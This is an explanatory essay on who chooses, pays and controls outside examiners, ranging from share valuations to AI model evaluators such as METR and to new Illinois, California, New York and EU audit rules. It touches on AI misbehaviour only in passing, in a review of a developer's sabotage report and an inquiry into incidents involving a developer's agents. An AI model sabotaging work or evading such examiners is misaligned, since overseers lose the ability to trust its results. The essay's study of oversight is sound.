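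This saves time, and it replaces one valuer's judgement with that of many investors who have risked their own money. But the method is weakest in squeeze-outs. By the time one shareholder owns 95% of a company, few shares are left to trade, and the price may follow the last takeover offer, as it did at Nexus. The Munich appeal court therefore used Sky's share price only as a minimum, noting that shares in companies controlled by a majority shareholder are regularly not liquid enough for anything more.

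### Delaware and Canada

In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, dissatisfied shareholders who give up their shares in a merger can ask a judge to determine the shares' fair value. The judge has to consider all relevant factors and arrive at a figure, which can be lower than the merger price. Shareholders who voted for the merger can't apply, and the result affects only those who applied.

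The risk of getting less discourages weak claims and makes a fair offer more attractive to the buyer. But small shareholders who can't afford to sue get nothing when someone else wins. Judges also have to choose between experts whose valuations are often far apart. The Delaware Supreme Court has therefore given considerable weight to a merger price that resulted from a "robust market check", in which other buyers had a real chance to bid. The judge then has to review how the parties reached the price again.

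German courts may not go that far. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2012 that they can't just check whether the negotiations were fair, because even independent parties may agree on a price for reasons other than the value of the shares. Germany also couldn't easily copy Delaware's two-way risk, since a German decision binds shareholders who never applied.

Canada requires an independent valuation earlier. Before certain deals with insiders, such as a takeover bid by a controlling shareholder, an independent valuer has to prepare a formal valuation. Shareholders get it without going to court and can compare it with the offer before they decide. If the valuer puts the shares at €90 to €110 and the insider offers €80, shareholders can see that the offer is below the range while they can still refuse it.

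Someone has to pay for a full valuation in every such deal, including those that nobody would have challenged. The valuer also has to work to the deal's timetable and will usually depend on the company's own business plan. If that plan is too pessimistic, the valuer can build a new model and still arrive at a price that is too low.

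## Who chooses and pays the examiner, and who controls publication

An examiner with all the logs and a strong harness may still produce the result the developer hoped for, even if nobody lies or asks for a favour. The developer may have chosen the examiner, paid it, offered it more work, controlled its access to the next model or had a say in what it published. Removing one of these influences often leaves the others in place. METR takes no fees from developers, for example, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets it.

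### How honest people reach a biased result

The choice of examiner can determine the result before the work begins. Suppose three honest examiners, using their usual harnesses, would measure 20%, 24% and 29%. The developer reads their earlier reports and hires the one that would get 20% because it prefers that examiner's methods. The published 20% is an honest measurement, but readers never learn that the other two would have measured 24% and 29%.

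Whoever pays the examiner decides how much work it can do. An examiner paid for two weeks stops after two weeks, perhaps just before finding a better harness. Payment can also bias borderline decisions. If the model has 38 clear successes on the 200 tasks and 12 ambiguous ones, an examiner could defend any score from 19% to 25%. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns that such biases can influence what experts notice and which evidence they pursue, even without conscious intent.

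Repeat business can change which examiners survive, even if none of them changes its behaviour. If developers rehire lenient examiners 90% of the time each year and strict ones 60% of the time, then after three years about seven in ten lenient examiners still have work, compared with two in ten strict ones. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get a top rating for its securities from one credit rating agency went to another.

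Even an unpaid examiner depends on the developer for access to its next model. Adan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lead to losing access, even if the company never threatens them. A reader commenting on METR's summary of its Frontier Risk Report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator."

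Control over publication can distort the public record even if the developer blocks only reports that contain real mistakes. Suppose five reports are favourable and five unfavourable, and three in each group contain a mistake. The developer naturally reads the unfavourable ones more closely, finds their three mistakes and blocks those reports. The public then sees five favourable reports and two unfavourable ones, although the examiners were evenly split.

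### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from pollution auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different system over two years and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

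They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. Factories in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the treatment group, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Separate technical teams went back and measured a random sample of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

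Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. In the treatment group, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully for the treatment factories, so their honesty depended at least partly on the terms they worked under.

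The treatment factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount relative to the variation between factories. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. The regulator could penalise factories that broke the limits, so more truthful reports gave factories a reason to pollute less. Truthful reports about an AI model might have less effect if nobody has the power to act on them.

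The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every treatment factory got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together. Perhaps the auditors mainly feared being caught, or perhaps they no longer worried about losing a client. The fixed fee may also have made it affordable to measure properly. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which hints at its effect, but by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the re-checks. An AI regulator that copied only the central pool would have no evidence from Gujarat that this works.

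The re-checks also depended on a second team being able to measure the same chimney and compare the readings, and AI examiners often have no equivalent check. Re-running the 200 tasks can check the 22% result in this way, but it can't check the elicitation. The experiment is therefore more relevant to scores than to judgements about risk.

### Enron and Wirecard

Corporate scandals are better known than the Gujarat experiment but are weaker evidence. Enron, an American energy company that had hidden much of its debt, went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other services. An auditor with that much extra income at stake has a strong reason to keep the client happy.

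Enron also influenced who at Andersen handled its accounts. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, lost his role in reviewing it in 2001 after Enron complained. A company that can't replace its examiner may still be able to get the most critical reviewer taken off the team.

The United States responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI that would bar an evaluator from selling a developer advice or helping it fix the faults the evaluator had found.

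Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in Asia turned out not to exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly about the money. An auditor that Wirecard wasn't paying could have made the same mistake. An AI evaluator would make a similar one by accepting a developer's summary of its test runs without asking for the server records.

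Wirecard also chose and paid KPMG to carry out a special investigation. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm whether much of Wirecard's claimed business was real. An examiner can therefore write a critical report about the company that pays it.

Neither scandal shows how often client-paid auditors go wrong, or how many frauds a differently appointed auditor would have caught. Most client-paid audits never lead to a scandal. At Enron, nobody can separate the effect of the audit fee from the effects of the consulting income, the long relationship or poor work. The Gujarat experiment had a control group, so it can answer the broader question of whether the terms of the audit matter.

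### Who pays AI evaluators

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR also takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

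METR accepts access and free tokens from developers, and Scripps News reports that it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The tokens can be worth a lot. The credits for the Hugging Face investigation were worth roughly $400,000. In their study of evaluators, Adan and colleagues treat philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control, but credits from a provider as only partly so. The provider may be able to withdraw credits at will.

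Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture's investment gives it a strong interest in continuing the relationship, in addition to any interest in the fee.

On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with leading AI companies and no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture would have difficulty meeting the first condition, because it and Anthropic announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. Anthropic says the work is too urgent to wait for another funding system, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government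 sources.

OpenAI said in its 2025 account of its external testing that it offered assessors payment, which some declined, and that no payment depended on the result. That rules out a bonus for favorable results, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. OpenAI named Apollo Research and three other groups in November, but the published descriptions of their terms don't make clear whether it is paying them.

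Donations can create conflicts of interest too. The Decoder reports that Brundage's organisation, AVERI, had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies. Those donors may want tougher scrutiny of their employers, but many AI employees also own shares in the companies AVERI might audit. Readers can judge such conflicts only if evaluators name their donors.

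### What developers may review or withhold

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025, it had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. METR reports an informal understanding that Anthropic would look for leaks of confidential information rather than approve the conclusions. Anthropic made no changes, which was a good outcome, but it depended partly on Anthropic keeping to that understanding. METR's terms have changed considerably since then.

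For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, the companies could approve which of their confidential information METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the report itself. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date, then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. The companies could still withdraw quietly. These terms didn't cover METR's two narrower reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that spring, and Anthropic could still veto those reviews.

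Publication became more contentious once developers planned to bring evaluators inside their companies. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, reported that on 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which might protect secrets but could also discourage staff from speaking freely.

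Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require cuts in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are much better than those in 2025 because readers can at least learn that METR objected to a cut.

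The team's access still has limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture as areas where Anthropic can require cuts. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but leaves fewer colleagues able to check the team's conclusions.

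Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Groups at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Groups at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic defends the approval requirement for new evaluators as a way to build a working relationship while the evaluators learn how its models operate. But if Anthropic also decides who moves up, a new evaluator has a reason to be agreeable until it is moved up.

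Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station examiners inside the bank. The comparison leaves out that a bank doesn't choose its supervisors and can't end the arrangement if it dislikes their findings.

OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek approval over the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters story, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed, but a report's tone and what comes first may still influence readers who only skim it.

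OpenAI's November 2026 agreements also give it influence before anyone starts writing. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams. Apollo will spend four months inside the company, but OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones isn't neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

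### What AEF-1 requires

Adan and colleagues summarise the main conditions in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. Evaluators need:

- enough technical access
- enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests
- enough time
- control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results

Evaluators must control the scope of their work and be open about their methods. These conditions can expose weak agreements. For example, evaluators don't seem to control the scope if the developer limits them to seven questions, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face investigation.

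Kalkar and colleagues explain that AEF-1 excludes anyone who directly owns shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. This is a sensible minimum, but it wouldn't reveal whether an evaluator depends on one developer for most of its income.

AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues note that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be assessed. An evaluation could therefore meet every condition even if the evaluator fears losing access later.

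The standard is voluntary, unlike the independence rules in some new state laws. People from evaluation organisations such as METR and Transluce helped write it. They know better than most which restrictions make a test useless, but they also have an interest in setting conditions their own organisations can meet.

### Which remedy closes which route

| Remedy | What it closes or weakens | What it leaves open |
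|---|---|---|
| A court or regulator appoints the examiner | The developer's choice of examiner, and most of the reward for pleasing it | Payment, access and publication, unless the law covers them too |
| Developers pay into a common fund | Dependence on a fee from one developer | The developer's choice of examiner, unless the fund also assigns examiners |
| Rotation | Hope of a renewed contract | The first choice of examiner, and work from other developers |
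| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job at the developer, and loyalty to a recent employer | The examiner's dependence on the developer for fees and access |
| A public register of conflicts | Secrecy about payments, shares and past jobs | The conflicts themselves |
| Several examiners | One examiner's power over the result | Mistakes they all make, and selective publication |

The party that pays the examiner doesn't have to be the one that appoints it. In a German squeeze-out, a court appoints the examiner. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person" to review a financial firm. Kalkar and colleagues explain that either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, but the firm always pays. If the regulator appoints the reviewer, the firm can't choose whoever seems most sympathetic.

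Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluation organisations that could benefit, propose a compulsory fund for AI that would also choose the examiner:

1. The law requires developers to pay fees into the fund.
2. Qualified evaluators submit a plan for each evaluation.
3. The fund assigns the work by rotation or competition. A developer can object to a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it can't choose a replacement.
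4. The fund pays for completed stages of the work, whatever the evaluator finds.
5. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, and neither the developer nor the first evaluator can block them.

The reserve matters because it resembles the re-checks in Gujarat. The plan would remove the main financial means of influencing an evaluator, but the developer could still weaken the report by delaying access. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want an independent body to settle access disputes, and they want examiners to be able to report that the evidence was insufficient. Developers would then gain less by withholding information.

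A voluntary fund would be weaker. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could set one up. That might be quick, but the Forum is an association of the developers being examined. If four of them paid equal shares, each could threaten to withdraw a quarter of the money. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder or give AI companies seats on its board.

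Even money in a separate trust can run out. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on online content. Meta can't take that money back, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the Board still depends on Meta for later top-ups.

Rotating examiners weakens their hope of repeat business but wastes experience. METR caught some problems in Anthropic's reports because it already knew the company and its models. A new examiner would have to learn about both first. There are also only a few large developers. If they still choose their own examiners, an examiner that leaves Anthropic after three years may hope for work from OpenAI, so it still benefits from a reputation for being easy to work with.

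Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. An auditor who hopes to join OpenAI has a reason to be lenient, and one who recently left may be examining their own work. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships. A public register is probably the cheapest remedy in the table, and it could start before any law or fund exists.

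Hiring several examiners makes it harder for one favourable choice to determine the result. In the example with results of 20%, 24% and 29%, hiring all three would show that the developer might be over its 25% threshold. But this works only if all three must publish. If the developer can block two of the reports, it can pay for all three and still release only the 20% result.

None of the remedies in the table secures continued access by itself. A contract could help by guaranteeing the examiner access to the next two models, whatever the examiner reports about the current one. It could also set a deadline for the developer's comments and allow cuts to the report only in agreed categories, as METR's terms with Anthropic do.

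### When most experts have ties to developers

Developers can object that strict rules would leave almost nobody to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues accept that qualified evaluators are few and that many have worked for developers or under contract to them. They also worry that evaluators and developers have the same friends and similar ideas about which risks matter, and that this could weaken scrutiny even if developers don't pay the evaluators.

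The number of eligible examiners depends on how broadly a rule excludes developers' former employees. In a hypothetical pool of 40 qualified people, 32 recently left one of four developers, eight from each. Excluding recent employees of any developer would leave only eight eligible people, while barring people only from examining their own former employer would leave 32 for each developer. But someone who left a rival may still own its shares and could gain from a harsh report, so a shareholding rule should cover competitors as well as the company under examination.

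The Gujarat experiment is somewhat encouraging because the researchers improved reporting mainly by changing the terms existing auditors worked under, without having to find people who had no ties to industry. AI examiners may respond the same way to random assignment and re-checks, at least when they are reporting something another team can measure.

Different parts of the work require different people. A careful software engineer from a university or audit firm could check whether the model really solved 44 of the 200 tasks. Whoever judges the elicitation probably needs to have built strong harnesses, perhaps at a developer. A mixed team could take advice from that person and leave the final conclusion to members without such ties. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest subcontractors and consortia where one organisation lacks the expertise.

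Examiners can also be biased against a developer. Someone who believes that advanced AI is dangerous may count ambiguous runs as successes and push the score above the threshold. Kalkar and colleagues would not let evaluators earn more for finding more failures, but they acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones. They also want evaluators to record their plan before testing begins. If the plan includes rules for scoring ambiguous runs, examiners have less discretion to score those 12 cases to match their expectations.

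## What laws and public commitments now require of outside examiners

Developers that invite examiners in voluntarily can usually set the terms, and few laws so far take any of that control away. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper. California passed two laws in September that regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. New York enacted an audit requirement in December 2025 and removed it three months later. In the European Union, the regulator can test a model itself.

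The Illinois and New York laws cover "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and sets no minimum revenue.

| Instrument | Who must be examined | Who selects the examiner | What the examination covers | Guaranteed access | What is published | Who is liable |
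|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The developer | Compliance with the Act's rules on safety policies and reports | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | A summary and a redacted audit report | The developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Whoever chooses to hire a designated organisation | The risks of an AI system | None | The state's criteria for examiners, but no audit results | The examiner can lose its designation |
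| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Whoever commissions the audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | None, but the auditor must report gaps | The auditor's registry entry | The auditor: removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | The developer, if it uses one | Whatever the two agree | None | How far outside evaluators were involved | The developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
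| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, if the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission | Compliance with the Act, or systemic risk | The model itself, including source code | No duty to publish the findings | The developer: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models, with exceptions | The developer | The model's systemic risks | Adequate access to the model and information | Summaries, where needed | No separate penalty, but the Act's fines still apply |

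### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its policy for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. From 1 January 2028, the developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section that contains this duty. The bill passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

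The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance with the whole section has reason to check whether the developer's published results are true. If the developer in the invented case ran its test five times and published only the lowest score, 22%, the auditor could report a possible violation. But the ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that honestly overlooked the 24 broken tasks might not have broken the law,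 even though its score was wrong. The Act also doesn't require the auditor to rerun any test, so the effect of this rule will depend largely on how thoroughly auditors apply it.

Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make them read these on its premises and restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that it needs to query the model to check a safety claim, but a developer could reply that documents are enough to establish compliance.

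The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. It doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a joint business such as the one between Accenture and Anthropic would. California's AB 1405 is broader, covering any financial, business, employment or other relationship likely to impair the auditor's independence.

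The developer also decides what to redact before publication, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as its reasons for secrecy allow. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state might sometimes obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit. The developer must keep its own copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

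Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which apply to developers that skip the audit or fail to follow their own framework. A first penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies that must be audited, which have revenue just above $500 million, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

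A developer can comply, instead of with the Illinois Act, with a federal law that the state has designated, provided that law requires third-party audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. Congress could still override the Illinois Act. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reported in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

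### California's rules for auditors

SB 813 requires a state agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" and procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work or have serious conflicts of interest. These organisations must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that developers are not required to hire one. The office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

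A developer might still hire an outside auditor because of lawsuits. In a lawsuit claiming that an AI system caused harm, an audit performed under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. If an attacker used the model that scored 22% and the victims sued, the developer could present the audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the victims could answer that the auditor never tested elicitation. This gives developers some reason to choose an audit that will withstand hostile questioning, which they would not have if any certificate gave them immunity.

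An earlier draft, described by the California State Assembly, would have created one set of standards for legal compliance and another for identifying systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum. The final law has no such division. It leaves the agency, together with working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, to decide what a good assessment should contain.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone to register with the state before offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Measuring only what a model can do would probably fall outside this definition, even though that work bears more directly on the model's safety.

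The most useful rule in California's AB 1405 requires auditors to describe in their reports anything in scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their access. Illinois requires auditors to describe the information they reviewed, but not what they asked for and didn't get. However, California auditors give their reports to the companies they audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them.

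Auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Anyone who had an important role in the subject of the audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that restriction. Auditors may therefore apply for a job there as soon as they sign the report. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of these independence rules.

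California's existing frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does not require audits. The state has therefore set rules for frontier audits before requiring any. The rules will matter more if developers commission audits voluntarily or if California later requires them.

### New York drops its audit

The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. She signed it on the condition that legislators amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the audit requirement, as Cooley explains. It also removed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

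The remaining duty is to disclose. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, including "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by saying so, which would at least tell readers that nobody outside had checked the result. As in Illinois, a false statement about catastrophic risk can break the law, but no auditor is required to check for false statements.

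The state's attorney general will enforce the Act. An office within New York's financial regulator will oversee it and can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements. The office probably could not use this power to bring back something like the audit, since legislators deliberately removed it.

Other American proposals would go further than New York's law. The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require large developers to hire independent verification organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees, according to DLA Piper. Virginia has passed a law, SB 384, that orders state officials to study whether such a system is feasible.

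### The European Commission's power to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Developers can do this themselves. The Act brings in an outside examiner through Article 92, which lets the European Commission evaluate a model in two situations:

- The information it has requested from the developer is not enough to establish whether the developer complies with the Act.
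- It wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

The Commission's AI Office can carry out the evaluation, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It has to give its reasons and set a deadline, and it may first discuss internal tests and safeguards with the developer. If the evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

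In the invented case, experts appointed by the Commission could test the claim that elicitation was strong enough by running the 200 tasks again, trying a stronger harness or writing new tasks. An Illinois auditor may never be able to do this. The developer would neither choose nor pay the experts. If it refused them access, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under a power it has had since 2 August 2026.

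However, Article 92 allows the Commission to test models but doesn't require it to test them or to publish what it finds. No model has to pass a Commission test before release, and a developer might never face one. The Illinois audit covers less but happens every year, so a developer knows that an auditor will ask for its records.

Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, and to give those outsiders adequate access, time and resources. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

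A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as another model whose risks have already been assessed, or if it searched early enough but found no qualified evaluator. Both exceptions are understandable, since repeating every test on a minor update would waste scarce expertise. But the first relies on the developer's own comparison. If its elicitation was too weak to reveal the new model's abilities, the developer could wrongly conclude that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one and skip the outside test that would have exposed the mistake.

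### Compliance with a policy and the truth of a result

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what a law or its own policy required, while verification of results checks whether the developer's claims about its model are true. The two can overlap, and how much depends largely on the wording of the policy.

Suppose the developer's policy is to run its 200-task test before release and withhold any model that scores 25% or more. An auditor confirms that the developer ran the test, that the records show 22% and that the responsible executive approved the release. The developer has complied with its policy, and the auditor does not need to ask whether more computing power would have raised the score to 30%.

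If the policy also promises to test the model with tools and computing power "at least as strong as a well-funded attacker would use", the auditor can't confirm compliance without judging the elicitation, and may have to run the model to do so. Part of the compliance audit then becomes verification of results. But the developer writes the policy and can leave that promise out.

The best argument for compliance audits is that auditors can already do them. The criteria are written down, and auditors are used to checking whether a company followed its own procedures. They need records and interviews, but they don't have to build a better test harness or decide how much danger is acceptable. Akerman, a law firm, notes that California and New York require safety frameworks but have no clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow them. Without one, a developer could publish an excellent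 policy and ignore it. Even a simple audit might catch a test that staff skipped to meet a launch date.

The Illinois timetable also gives auditors roughly a year and a half to prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Compliance audits could make later verification easier, because a developer that expects an annual audit has a reason to keep complete logs of its test runs. The higher AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues, which involve checking the results themselves, depend on such logs.

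The main objection is that a developer can comply perfectly with a weak policy, and can even look better in an audit for having one. Suppose developer A promises three outside tests before each release and carries out only two, while developer B promises outside tests "where appropriate" and carries out none. The auditor reports a deviation at A and may find nothing wrong at B. A might also face a penalty for not following its own framework. Readers comparing the two reports could conclude that B is more careful, and A's lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next year.

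The Illinois Act limits this problem in two ways. A developer's framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and risks from using models inside the company. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, such as raising its threshold from 25% to 40%, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

But the Act doesn't set a minimum for any of the ten topics. A framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York is a little stricter, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, but it has no audit to check this. A threshold of 40% could satisfy either law if the developer explained it clearly. Fixing this would require someone other than the developer to set minimum standards for thresholds and elicitation, at least for dangers that experts know how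 to measure. California's agency may develop some of these criteria under SB 813, but no developer has to use them.

Until then, a compliance audit is useful for what it covers. If an auditor reports that a developer "substantially complied" with Illinois law, readers should not assume that an outsider has confirmed the 22% unless the auditor says so when describing its methods.

### Voluntary commitments

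Some voluntary arrangements give examiners better access than American law guarantees. METR's team at Anthropic can use internal tools, while an Illinois auditor might only get documents in a reading room. But Illinois law requires an audit every year, while embedded evaluators stay only as long as the company keeps its promise. The promises Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 also let each company negotiate its own terms, and OpenAI's assessors have to accept much tighter limits.

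External review of Anthropic's risk reports can depend on whether someone chooses to request it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so when the commentator thezvi wrote about it. METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed examined only one of the report's claims. It found that the report understated the acceleration, which is a good reason to review the other claims too.

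METR's inquiry into incidents involving Anthropic's agents also depends on the company's cooperation. METR is a private organisation and can't order a developer to hand over logs, whereas the European Commission can demand information and fine a developer that refuses. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too, so a company that broke it would face no penalty under the accord itself.

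State laws may give some of these promises legal force. Illinois and New York require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a developer commits in its framework to outside review of every risk report, skipping a review could become a violation. From 2028, the Illinois auditor would also have to check whether the review took place.

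A developer can avoid this by announcing the review in a blog post and leaving it out of the framework. The ban on misleading statements would still prevent the developer from claiming in the post that a review had happened if it hadn't. But a developer that sincerely promised a review and later changed its mind would probably not have made a false statement. Anyone assessing a new commitment to outside review should check whether it appears in the developer's framework.
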